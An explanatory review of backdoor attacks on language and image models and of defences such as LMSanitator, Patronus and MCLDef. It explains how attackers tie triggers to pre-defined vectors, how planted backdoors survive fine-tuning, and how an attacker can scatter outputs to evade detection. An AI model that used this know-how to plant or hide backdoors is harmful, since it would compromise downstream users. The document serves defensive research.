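# Backdoor defences that move a model's hidden states away from attack vectors, and how they are evaluated layer by layer

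## What does a backdoor change inside a model?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a word, phrase, writing style or image pattern the attacker chose. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the first such attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues published BadNets. They added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed the labels on those pictures to a class they chose. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class. Researchers have since built backdoors into text classifiers and large language models.

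A model computes a long series of vectors between input and answer, and the trigger changes the answer by shifting them. Some defences therefore act on the vectors, either pushing them away from where the attacker needs them, pulling them towards their values in a clean model, or subtracting the shift. Such a defence can correct the answer and still leave most of the shift in place, so researchers also compare the vectors layer by layer.

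### Layers, hidden states and the final head

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer uses attention to mix information from other tokens into each token's vector, then uses a feed-forward network to transform each vector separately. The vector a layer produces for a token is that token's hidden state at that layer.

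BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, features in much of the early backdoor research on text. Its basic version has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each. BERT places a special token, written [CLS], in front of every input. This token has a hidden state at every layer, but in the usual set-up, which *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) takes as its baseline, only the last one goes to the classification head, the small final component that turns a vector into an output. The head holds a matrix W with one row per class. *A Probabilistic Model for Node Classification in Directed Graphs* (2025) gives its computation as

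Z = softmax(C Wᵀ)

where C is the final [CLS] vector. The product gives one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Generative models such as Llama produce text one token at a time. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and those before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt. The head uses that token's final-layer state to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Researchers therefore often examine the last-token state in generative models, where they would examine [CLS] in BERT. Many image classifiers have channels instead of tokens. Each channel is a grid of numbers that responds to some visual pattern, and a trigger can shift those numbers too.

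### Triggers and the two standard scores

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives an example. Someone trains a small language model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target answer to the user's wrong suggestion. After training, when a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the phrase comes before the question.

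The attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoored model is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

ASR = successful triggered inputs / all triggered inputs

Clean accuracy = correct answers on clean inputs / all clean inputs

In Khilar's example, a working backdoor has an ASR near 1.00, while clean accuracy stays at about 0.88. A drop in clean accuracy would reveal the attack.

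A backdoor's trigger can be a rare letter string such as "cf", exclamation marks in place of full stops, an unusual sentence structure or mock-Shakespearean English, according to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025). Part of a trigger can also be enough to activate the backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted the trigger "BadMagic" in Llama-2-7B-Chat to make it comply with harmful requests. The full word worked on 35 of 50 requests, and the fragment "gic" worked on 16.

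Scoring generative models takes more care, because "the intended result" has no single definition. Li and colleagues had a second language model judge whether the response answered the harmful request. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, counted a response as a success if a keyword search found no refusal in it. Nonsense would therefore pass the keyword search, though it would fail Li and colleagues' test. It also helps to measure how often the behaviour occurs without the trigger. In one of the Qwen2.5-7B models that Iwahana and colleagues tested, the rate was 74.75% with the trigger and 23.23% without it, so the trigger accounts for only about 50 points. Since free text has no single correct answer, they replaced clean accuracy with a score from 0 to 10 for the helpfulness of the model's replies.

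### What the defender knows

A typical victim downloads a model whose history they don't know. Zhou and colleagues describe practitioners who fine-tune open models on public datasets, so an attacker can plant a backdoor in either the model or the data. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a setting for image classifiers in which the defender has the infected model and usually a small set of clean data. The defender can inspect and change the weights but does not know the trigger.

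Defences differ in their other assumptions, and one that looks strong may assume a lot about what the defender knows or has. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows the backdoor's purpose, such as making the model answer harmful requests. Khilar assumes that the defender has the original model behind the suspect one and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that original, but many users have neither.

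A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR). The ASR figures in papers come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves and so could test it.

### The shift inside

Studies of several kinds of model show directly that triggers shift internal values. For image classifiers, *UNIT* (2024) compares the values of selected neurons on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered pictures. The two sets of values are far apart in backdoored models but indistinguishable in a clean model. These neurons had already been identified as responsible for the backdoor, so the result does not show that a whole layer shifts as much.

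In BERT-type sentiment classifiers, a backdoor changes the attention step. Parallel units called attention heads carry out this step. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) found heads that gave most weight to a telling word such as "brilliant" in a clean review, but shifted that weight to the trigger word "entirely" when it was present. Removing such heads raised accuracy on triggered reviews, so they seem to contribute to the backdoor.

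Li and colleagues compared hidden states at different layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger. At layer 1, the two harmful groups looked alike. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered group had moved towards the harmless one, and at layer 31 it was more similar to the harmless requests than to the untriggered harmful ones. The attacker's target region can therefore lie close to ordinary hidden states.

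*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) uses Gaperon, a family of English-French models with a backdoor that makes them continue an English prompt in French when they see a three-word Latin phrase. Earlier work on the 8-billion-parameter version found that early attention heads gather the phrase into the last token's position. The middle layers then carry the signal in a form that ordinary tests for language miss, and the final layer's feed-forward network turns it into French words.

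To put a number on the shift, Zheng and colleagues introduced the trigger-activated change. They ran the same test pictures through a backdoored image classifier with and without the trigger and, for each channel, averaged the size of the difference. Iwahana and colleagues adapted the measure to generative models by averaging the difference vectors themselves, which keeps the direction:

TACₗ = (1/n) Σᵢ [hₗ(xᵢ with trigger) − hₗ(xᵢ)]

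Here hₗ(x) is the hidden state at layer l for input x, and n is the number of inputs. Suppose two inputs have the clean states (1, 2) and (3, 0), and the trigger turns these into (2, 6) and (2, 4). The differences are (1, 4) and (−1, 4), and their average is (0, 4). The changes in the first number cancel, leaving the part of the shift that the inputs share. The 2022 version would give 1 for the first number and 4 for the second, because it averages absolute values. Only the later version yields a vector that a defence could subtract. Both versions require the trigger, so they are useful to researchers but usually not to defenders.

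Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare two such vectors. It is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. If a second trigger causes the change (3, 4), its cosine similarity with (0, 4) is 16 / (4 × 5) = 0.8. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so (0, 4) and (0, 40) have a similarity of 1. A defence that shrank the trigger's shift to a tenth of its size without turning it would not change the cosine similarity.

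A shift found inside a model may not be the cause of the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues split hidden states into separate features and looked for those that respond to the trigger. For the German version of the backdoor, at layer 15 of the larger model, the best feature separated triggered prompts from others with an F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1) of about 0.95. Yet removing the candidate features lowered the rate of German output by at most two percentage points. Khilar found the same problem in the weights. A statistic computed from a selection of early-layer weights identified the trigger, but resetting all of those weights to their original values still left an ASR of 0.97.

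### Three levels at which a defence can work

A defence may change the output, the final-layer vector, or the hidden states at all layers. A toy model with two layers shows how much these changes can differ. It represents each review with two numbers. The first is −1 for a negative review and 1 for a positive one, and the second is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. Layer 1 leaves both numbers unchanged. Layer 2 multiplies the second by 3. The head adds the two numbers and outputs "positive" if the sum is above zero.

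A clean negative review ends as (−1, 0), scores −1 and gets the answer "negative". With the trigger, it ends as (−1, 3), scores 2 and gets the answer "positive". The attack succeeds on every negative review. The table shows how three possible repairs change the result for a triggered negative review.

| Repair | Layer 1 state | Layer 2 state | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 1) | (−1, 3) | 2 | positive |
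| Head ignores the second number | (−1, 1) | (−1, 3) | −1 | negative |
| Layer 2 sets the second number to 0 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | −1 | negative |
| Layer 1 sets the second number to 0 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | negative |

All three repairs reduce the ASR to zero and leave clean accuracy unchanged, so the two standard scores do not distinguish them. The first repair changes no hidden states. The trigger-activated change is still (0, 1) at layer 1 and (0, 3) at layer 2, and the trigger may work again if a user later trains a new head for another task. The second repair removes the trigger-activated change from the final vector but leaves it at layer 1, and only the third removes it at every layer.

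Conversely, a defence can change the final state without changing the answer. If it moved the state from (−1, 3) to (−1, 2), the score would still be 1 and the answer still "positive".

Real models leave more room for this than the toy model does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that other tokens and intermediate layers hold information that the final [CLS] vector discards, so a clean [CLS] vector is only weak evidence that the rest of the network is clean. The backdoor mechanism may also be redundant. In a 32-layer model, Khilar found that no single block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, although the first eight layers together were.

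### What a defence can measure against

A defence needs a reference to move hidden states in a useful direction. An adversarial reference is any vector that represents the compromised state. The most direct one is the attacker's own vector. In some attacks, the attacker trains the model to produce a pre-defined vector as its output representation whenever the trigger is present. A defender who recovers that vector knows exactly which vector to move hidden states away from.

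Most backdoors have no such fixed target. The backdoored model's own hidden state on a triggered input can then serve, if the defender has the trigger or some substitute that produces a similar state. A looser option is an estimated direction. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, take the average state over triggered prompts and subtract the average over clean ones:

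v = mean h(triggered prompts) − mean h(clean prompts)

When both groups contain the same prompts, v equals the trigger-activated change. Otherwise, v also includes differences in subject and wording. How well the defence works depends heavily on the backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues used a direction estimated from a single backdoor. It cut the attack success rate by 77% for a backdoor that makes a model refuse requests, but had no effect on one that flips sentiment labels.

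A benign reference is a clean model, or the hidden states it produces. Mahmoud and colleagues also used one, running a clean model and its backdoored counterpart on identical prompts. Because the prompts were identical, any difference between the two must come from the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning could also cause such a difference, since it changes weights too. Khilar ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning had changed the model's response to it, and the rankings for two unrelated clean versions of the same model correlated at 0.78.

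Which hidden states count as benign also depends on the input. In the Llama-2 model that Li and colleagues studied, the trigger moved the hidden states of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. A defence that moved every hidden state towards those of harmless requests would have moved them in the same direction as the trigger. For a harmful request, the useful reference is the state that a clean model computes for the same request, which leads to a refusal.

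## How is a trigger tied to a fixed vector, and how can a defender find that vector?

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a general-purpose model usually doesn't know what its users will do with it. One user may train it to filter spam and another to sort news, so the attacker cannot pick a target label in advance. Task-agnostic backdoors instead tie the trigger to a pre-defined vector, whatever the rest of the input contains. The attacker then publishes the model for others to adapt.

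Three such attacks appeared in 2021 and 2022. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) introduced NeuBA and tested it on BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and the image classifiers VGGNet and ViT. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) introduced POR, short for "predefined output representation". *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced BToP, which adapts the idea to models that classify a text by filling in a blank.

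### The two loss terms

Training lowers a loss, which is a number that measures error. All three attacks minimise the sum of two losses:

L = L_backdoor + L_clean

L_backdoor = average over inputs x of distance( f(x with trigger t), vₜ )

Here f gives the output vector that a head will later take as input, and vₜ is the pre-defined vector for trigger t. Suppose vₜ is (1, 1) and the model currently outputs (0.5, −1) for a triggered sentence. The differences are −0.5 and −2, so the mean squared error is (0.25 + 4) / 2 = 2.125. Training reduces this error until the output for every triggered sentence is close to (1, 1).

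With L_backdoor alone, clean sentences would drift to the same vector, as Shen and colleagues point out, and the model would be useless. L_clean prevents that. In NeuBA and BToP, it is the loss of the ordinary pre-training task on clean inputs, which for text means guessing hidden words. POR uses a second, frozen copy of the clean model and penalises any difference between the two copies' outputs:

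L_clean = sum over tokens i of MSE( f(token i), f_frozen(token i) )

The attacker in POR also relies on a benign reference. On triggered text, POR applies the same penalty to every token except the attacked one.

| Attack | Token whose output the attacker fixes | Distance to the vector | What keeps clean inputs normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | [CLS] in text encoders | mean squared error | the original pre-training task |
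| POR | [CLS], or all tokens for tasks that label each word | mean squared error | matching a frozen clean copy |
| BToP | the blank, or mask token | straight-line distance | guessing hidden words |

The extra training is light. Xu and colleagues used 30,000 sentences and went through them once.

Some task-agnostic attacks have no pre-defined vector. BadPre (2021) trains the model to fill the gaps in triggered text with wrong words. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes another attack, UOR (2024), as automatically finding an output for each trigger through contrastive learning, which groups similar examples and separates different ones. Triggered outputs may still cluster under UOR, but the attacker does not choose where.

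### From a fixed vector to a fixed label

Suppose a user downloads the model and adds a linear head that detects spam. The head computes the scores W h + b from the output vector h, where b adds a constant for each label. Let the row of W for "spam" be (2, −1), the row for "not spam" be (−1, 1), and both constants be zero. A clean email with the vector (−1, 2) scores −4 for spam and 3 for not spam, so the head labels it "not spam". If the trigger changes the email's vector to (1, 1), the scores become 1 and 0, and the head labels it "spam". Every other email with the trigger also has the vector (1, 1), so it gets the same scores and label.

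The attacker never saw this task and could not have predicted the label. If training had given the head the rows (−2, 1) and (1, 0), the same vector would score −1 and 1, which means "not spam". Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger's label changed with the random seed they used for fine-tuning. The attacker therefore has to test the finished system to learn what each trigger does.

For this reason attackers plant several triggers with different vectors. Shen and colleagues chose opposite vectors, v and −v. These give the scores W v + b and −W v + b, which is the closest the attacker can get to reversing the scores without controlling W and b. In the spam example, (−1, −1) scores −1 for "spam" and 0 for "not spam", so the second trigger produces "not spam". If the constants in b are too uneven, both triggers produce the same label. For example, if the constant for "spam" is 2 points higher,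 "spam" leads by 3 points for v and by 1 point for −v.

With more than two labels, the attacker wants vectors spread across the space. For the POR-2 variant, Shen and colleagues split BERT's 768 output numbers into three blocks and set each block to all 1 or all −1, which gives eight vectors. POR-1 uses nine vectors that change step by step from all −1 to all 1. On a news task with four labels, POR-2's triggers reached 95% of the labels on average and POR-1's reached 75%. On a task with nine labels, the figures were 67.8% and 45.6%. Doubling the number of triggers raised these to 82% and 58%, so an attacker who wants one particular label may still not get it.

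Published attack success rates (ASR) are high, but they depend on how researchers measure them. For BERT, Zhang and colleagues report 92% to 100% with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but they took the best result for each label from several fine-tuning seeds. Shen and colleagues tested the NeuBA model its makers released, inserting each trigger once at the start of a text, and measured an average ASR of 31%. Their own attack reached 78% with the same triggers. For BToP on RoBERTa-large, Xu and colleagues report 99.5%, but they counted a success if any of six triggers changed a correct answer.

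### Why later training often leaves the backdoor in place

The link between trigger and vector can survive fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning normally updates all of a model's weights. Fine-tuning only corrects errors on the user's own examples, and a rare trigger hardly ever occurs in them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on BERT with triggers of different rarity. Triggers that occurred in the fine-tuning data were much weaker, with an average ASR below 20% on a spam task. Larger update steps during fine-tuning also weakened the backdoor but risked reducing clean performance.

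Zhang and colleagues also tried resetting the part of the model nearest the output. In BERT, resetting the small layer between the [CLS] state and the head cut the two attack success rates on a sentiment task from 100% and 93% to 58% and 7%. In VGGNet, resetting the last layer had almost no effect. They concluded that BERT stores the backdoor mainly in its top layers. That may be true only of NeuBA, because when Zhao and colleagues reset top layers of a BERT model with a POR-1 backdoor, the attack success rate on the same task stayed at 99%.

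Many users prompt-tune a model instead of fine-tuning all of it. They freeze the model and train a small number of added parameters, so one copy can serve many tasks. P-tuning adds trainable vectors to the input, with about 0.01% as many parameters as fine-tuning would change. P-tuning v2 adds them at every attention layer, raising the share to between 0.1% and 3%.

Freezing a model's weights also preserves any backdoor in them. If the user trains only a head, f does not change, so a triggered input still produces vₜ and the head assigns that vector some label. Added prompts can shift the output slightly, but the weights that map the trigger to vₜ stay the same. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning with prompt-tuning on a RoBERTa-base model with a POR backdoor. As the training set grew, the attack success rate gradually fell for the fine-tuned model but stayed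 high for the prompt-tuned one.

### What the outputs look like

Zhao and colleagues measured how a backdoor of this type changes BERT's outputs by taking average cosine similarities between output vectors in a clean model and a backdoored one.

| Inputs compared | Clean BERT | Backdoored BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean with clean | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Triggered with triggered | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Clean with triggered | 0.97 | 0.08 |

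The value of 0.97 means that in a clean model, adding the trigger to a sentence turns the output by about 14 degrees, so the trigger has no more effect than any other odd word. In the backdoored model, the value is 0.08, or about 85 degrees, so the triggered output is almost perpendicular to the clean one.

The value of 0.99 is the similarity between outputs for different sentences that contain the same trigger. These outputs point in almost the same direction because L_backdoor has pulled them all to one vector. In the clean model, the similarity is 0.65, about the same as for sentences without the trigger, because the outputs still depend on each sentence's content.

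The top row shows the effect of L_clean. Clean sentences are nearly as different from one another in the backdoored model as in the clean one, so someone who looks only at clean inputs sees little unusual.

### LMSanitator searches for the vector

Earlier defenders tried to recover the trigger itself, a method called trigger inversion that the defence MCLDef also uses. The usual approach is to look for a small change to the input that makes the model give every text the same label. This is difficult for text because words are discrete, so an optimiser can't adjust a word slightly as it can the brightness of a pixel. A pre-trained model also has no task labels yet, so the defender has no target label to search for.

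Wei and colleagues therefore built LMSanitator to recover the pre-defined vector rather than the trigger. They compared it with PICCOLO, a leading trigger-inversion tool, on 12 encoders with POR backdoors. LMSanitator recovered at least one true vector from every encoder, while PICCOLO recovered none of the true triggers.

The search starts with 2,000 clean sentences and two frozen copies of the suspect model. One copy reads the sentences as they are. For the other copy, LMSanitator inserts seven adjustable vectors among the vectors of the words. These can take any value and need not correspond to real words, so ordinary gradient methods can tune them. They are tuned to achieve two things:

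- **Distance:** the outputs of the two copies should be as far apart as possible.
- **Low diversity:** the altered outputs should be as similar as possible across different sentences.

In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, the trigger moves every sentence's representation a long way and to the same place, and these two effects are the signs of a backdoor. When the inserted vectors have both effects, LMSanitator records the output as a candidate for vₜ.

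The search often gets stuck, so LMSanitator restarts it many times from different words. With a single trigger in RoBERTa-large, only about one run in 20 succeeded. An additional loss term steers each run away from the vectors that earlier runs found. In a BERT-base model, LMSanitator found three different vectors in 53 runs with this term, but only two in 1,000 runs without it.

LMSanitator then rejects candidates whose inserted vectors lie outside the range of real word vectors, and those that move the outputs without bringing them together, which also happens in clean models. If any candidate remains after about 30 runs, the model is classified as backdoored. The user can discard the model, or run a longer search and monitor the model in use.

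Monitoring compares only the signs of the model's output with those of a stored vector. Suppose the stored vector has the signs (+, +, −, −, +). The output (0.9, 1.2, −0.7, −0.1, 0.8) matches all five signs, while (0.3, −0.5, −0.2, 0.6, 0.1) matches three. LMSanitator raises an alarm when more than 80% of the signs match. For BERT-base, that is about 614 of 768 signs, compared with about 384 expected by chance. Wei and colleagues found that triggered inputs usually matched over 90% of the signs and clean inputs under 70%. After an alarm, LMSanitator deletes single words, then longer runs of words, until the output no longer matches the stored vector. The model then classifies the remaining text.

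### How well LMSanitator works

Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator on 960 BERT and RoBERTa models, half of them backdoored, and it correctly classified 92.8% as backdoored or clean. Accuracy was 98% for BERT-base but 85% for RoBERTa-large, where it missed 11 of 30 NeuBA models. In a separate test on 42 models of 12 types, each with six backdoors, it found 239 of the 252 pre-defined vectors after 1,000 runs per model. It also found 11 of the 12 vectors in two NeuBA models from the public model library Hugging Face.

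The search also found vectors that no attacker had chosen. Wei and colleagues traced one of them to a combination of two triggers. Inserting "qt" and "pt" together produced an output very close to that vector.

On one consumer graphics card, checking whether BERT-base had a backdoor took 7 minutes, and the full search for attack vectors took about three and a half hours. For XLNet-large, the slowest model, the check took 44 minutes and the full search just over 24 hours. Monitoring made each prediction about 7% to 20% slower.

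Monitoring brought the ASR below 5% in 50 of 72 combinations of model, task and attack, and below 1% in 40. These figures are probably too favourable, because Wei and colleagues first added to the monitor any pre-defined vectors that the search had missed. They argued that a real attacker would not know which vectors the defender had found. But they also counted an attack as successful if any of its six triggers worked, and an attacker who can try all six needs only one whose vector the monitor lacks. Even with the complete list, the ASR for NeuBA on a five-star review task was 37% in BERT-base.

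An attacker who knows how LMSanitator works can try to scatter the triggered outputs so that they no longer look alike. This makes the backdoor harder to find, but it also makes the attack less reliable, because its reliability depends on the fixed vector. Wei and colleagues simulated such scattering with POR on RoBERTa-base. With moderate scattering, the attack success rate (ASR) was 78% and LMSanitator caught half of the models. With slightly more, it caught 3%, but the ASR fell to 41% and the attacker had largely lost control over which label a trigger produced.

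### The parameter-shift objection

Zhao and colleagues object that stored vectors go out of date when a user fine-tunes the whole model, because changing the weights also moves the outputs for triggered inputs. They call this the parameter shift problem.

The spam head from earlier shows why this would matter. Suppose the defender has stored (1, 1), but after fine-tuning the triggered emails land at (1.5, −0.5). The cosine similarity with the stored vector is only 0.45, and just one of the two signs matches, so the monitor doesn't flag them. But the head gives the new vector a score of 3.5 for spam and −2 for not spam. The attack still works because it only needs triggered inputs to land together on one side of the boundary between labels, not on the original vector.

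Backdoors survive full fine-tuning often enough to be a concern. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on BERT, POR-1 kept an attack success rate of 100% on a sentiment task and 80% on a review task with 585,000 training examples. They did not run LMSanitator's monitor on these fine-tuned models, so their results don't show how often it would fail on them.

### Patronus searches for the trigger

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not the trigger. If "cf" activates the backdoor in the downloaded model, a defender can block the same word in the fine-tuned one. Zhao and colleagues therefore returned to searching for triggers. Their defence, Patronus, still uses the model's outputs to judge each guess.

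Patronus starts with eight random words and inserts them into clean sentences. It scores the guesses with a contrastive loss, which is low when sentences with the same inserted word have similar outputs, and when those outputs are far from the outputs for clean sentences and for other inserted words. To improve a guess, Patronus estimates how the loss would change if another word w replaced the current word t:

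estimated change = (e_w − e_t) · g

Here e_w and e_t are the two words' input vectors, and g is the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in e_t. Suppose e_t is (1, 1) and g is (0.5, −1). A word with the vector (0, 2) gives (−1, 1) · (0.5, −1) = −1.5, and a word with the vector (2, 1) gives 0.5. The first word is the better choice because it should lower the loss. Patronus can use this estimate to rank the whole vocabulary without running the model on every word.

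Patronus can search for triggers greedily, replacing one word at a time with the most promising candidate, or use a slower beam search that keeps the three best combinations at each step. After each round, it excludes the triggers it has found and searches again.

Each candidate word then counts as a trigger only if it meets two conditions based on cosine similarity. Adding the word to a sentence must produce an output whose similarity to the clean output is below 0.4, and different sentences containing the word must produce outputs whose similarity to each other is above 0.9. In one backdoored BERT model, the true trigger "ak" scored about 0.00 and 1.00 on these two measures, while the harmless candidate "housemates" scored 0.93 and 0.72.

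Patronus flagged 435 of 436 backdoored models and none of 15 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18%. Finding every trigger is harder, and success depends on the type of trigger. Some triggers are single tokens such as "dh", and others are whole words such as "pulchritude", which BERT splits into four tokens. The table gives the share of triggers found and the total hours for 30 models.

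| Trigger type | Attack | Patronus, beam search | Patronus, greedy | Rebuilt LMSanitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | NeuBA | 100%, 12.2 h | 92.9%, 1.9 h | 90.5%, 20.1 h |
| Single token | POR-1 | 100%, 31.1 h | 89.5%, 4.4 h | 91.8%, 103.6 h |
| Single token | POR-2 | 98.9%, 31.8 h | 93.7%, 4.4 h | 92.5%, 83.7 h |
| Whole word | NeuBA | 86.3%, 14.9 h | 77.9%, 3.2 h | 75.8%, 23.7 h |
| Whole word | POR-1 | 77.0%, 31.3 h | 58.6%, 4.7 h | 60.9%, 60.2 h |
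| Whole word | POR-2 | 83.6%, 31.6 h | 64.9%, 4.7 h | 70.2%, 48.6 h |

Beam search found nearly all single-token triggers but on average only 82% of whole words (Zhao and colleagues give 86% in their text). It took about an hour per model for the POR attacks. The last column shows a version of LMSanitator whose search Zhao and colleagues rebuilt to look for words, so the table compares two ways of searching for triggers and doesn't show whether it is better to search for triggers or vectors.

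The defender also has to guess the type of trigger. Patronus has one mode for single tokens and another for whole words, which it draws from a list of 7,000. Each mode often misses the other's triggers. In tests on BERT, neither mode detected the other type under POR, so a careful user would run both. Only 41% of the single tokens Patronus flagged were triggers the attacker had planted, compared with 83% of the whole words. Zhao and colleagues attribute the extra ones to combinations of triggers, much as Wei and colleagues did for their extra vectors.

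Once it has a list of triggers, Patronus can block inputs that contain them or retrain the model. One way to retrain it is to add the triggers to the user's training examples while keeping the correct labels. For POR-2 on the sentiment task, this cut BERT's ASR from nearly 100% to 10%, close to the 8% that a clean model reaches through ordinary mistakes. But when Zhao and colleagues plotted the outputs, clean and triggered inputs still formed separate groups. The head had learned to label both groups correctly, but the trigger still moved the vector.

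The other option is to retrain the model before the user adapts it, so that its output for each triggered sentence moves closer to its output for the same sentence without the trigger. This reduced the ASR to 9%, and the two groups merged in the plot. It worked less well on offensive-language detection, where the ASR was 46% after retraining, compared with 31% in a clean model.

Nearly all of these tests used encoders. The only generative model tested was the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, which Zhao and colleagues used as a classifier.

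### What a frozen model changes

The parameter-shift objection is much weaker for prompt-tuning, the setting for which Wei and colleagues designed LMSanitator. Prompt-tuning leaves the pre-trained weights as they were during the search, so the stored vectors remain useful. Wei and colleagues had reported the drift themselves, two years before Patronus. They trained a backdoored RoBERTa-base model on 6,000 news items and plotted its outputs for triggered inputs. The outputs were close to the pre-defined vector after prompt-tuning but far from it after fine-tuning.

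Freezing the original parameters does not keep the outputs completely constant, because the added parameters also affect them. LMSanitator worked better with P-tuning than with P-tuning v2, and Wei and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of parameters that P-tuning v2 adds. However, they tested P-tuning only against BToP and P-tuning v2 only against NeuBA and POR, so the different attacks could also explain the result. Obliviate, a 2025 defence that also works with small sets of added parameters, does not search for the vector.

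The objection also does not apply to detection, because a user can search the downloaded model for pre-defined vectors before any fine-tuning and reject the model if the search succeeds. Drift is a problem only for someone who wants to keep a backdoored model, fine-tune all of it and monitor its outputs.

Even then, the stored vectors could be useful. Wei and colleagues describe a simpler monitor that passes each input through the original pre-trained model and compares the output with the stored vectors before running the task model. They rejected it as too slow because it increased the time for 1,000 predictions with BERT-base from 8.4 to 16.8 seconds. But the original model never changes, so fine-tuning a separate copy would not stop the original's outputs from matching the stored vectors. Wei and colleagues timed this monitor only with prompt-tuned models, so its value for fine-tuned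 ones is untested.

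## How does a defence push hidden states away from an adversarial reference?

When Patronus retrains a model, it only pulls triggered outputs towards clean ones. Other defences also include a repulsion term in their loss. This term decreases as some vector in the model moves further from an adversarial reference.

### MCLDef places one vector between two references

*Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (Yue, Xia and colleagues, 2022) introduced MCLDef for image classifiers. MCLDef works on features, the vectors that a classifier computes just before its final layer. In backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the features of clean pictures formed one cluster per class, and those of triggered pictures formed a separate cluster. Yue and colleagues reasoned that breaking up this separate cluster would disable the backdoor, but that scattering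 its features at random would lower clean accuracy.

The defender has the backdoored model and 5% of the training data in clean form, which is 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10. The defender must also know the attacker's target label. MCLDef first recovers a trigger with the search method of Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence. It stamps a pattern Δ onto a picture x through a mask m that marks the pixels to replace:

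x̂ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

It then adjusts m and Δ until the model gives stamped pictures the target label, while penalising large masks. Without the penalty, the search could replace the whole picture with one from the target class.

Next, MCLDef copies the model and retrains the copy while the old model stays frozen. For each clean picture x and its stamped version x̂, it uses three features:

- z is the copy's feature for x̂.
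- z_clean is the old model's feature for x.
- z_trig is the old model's feature for x̂.

The loss for one picture is

L = −log [ exp(sim(z, z_clean)/τ) / ( exp(sim(z, z_clean)/τ) + exp(sim(z, z_trig)/τ) ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a temperature that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Yue and colleagues set τ to 0.5. The adversarial reference is z_trig and the benign reference is z_clean. Both come from the backdoored model, which behaves normally on clean pictures, so the defender needs no separate clean model.

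Suppose that early in training z has a similarity of 0.1 with the clean feature and 0.9 with the triggered one. The two exponentials are exp(0.2) = 1.22 and exp(1.8) = 6.05, so the fraction is 1.22 / 7.27 = 0.168 and the loss is 1.78. If training swaps the two similarities, the fraction becomes 6.05 / 7.27 = 0.832 and the loss falls to 0.18.

Against the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, MCLDef cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.6% to 2.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 82.2%. Much simpler repairs also did well, with ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean images cutting the ASR to 12.8% and Neural Cleanse's own repair cutting it to 3.6%.

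MCLDef did worse against Sig, an attack that adds faint wave-like stripes across the whole image. The ASR fell to 3.6%, but clean accuracy dropped from 84.6% to 73.8%. Yue and colleagues attribute this to poor recovery of the trigger. When they gave MCLDef the true stripes instead, the ASR was zero and clean accuracy was 81.9%. The mask penalty may explain the poor recovery, since it favours small triggers and these stripes cover every pixel.

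### The loss depends only on the gap

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by its top line gives a simpler form of the same loss:

L = log( 1 + exp( −[sim(z, z_clean) − sim(z, z_trig)] / τ ) )

The loss depends only on the difference between the two similarities. Similarities of 0.9 to the clean feature and 0.1 to the triggered feature give a loss of 0.18, and so do similarities of 0 and −0.8, because both pairs differ by 0.8. In the second case, z is perpendicular to the clean feature, so the defence has moved z away from the triggered feature without recovering the clean one.

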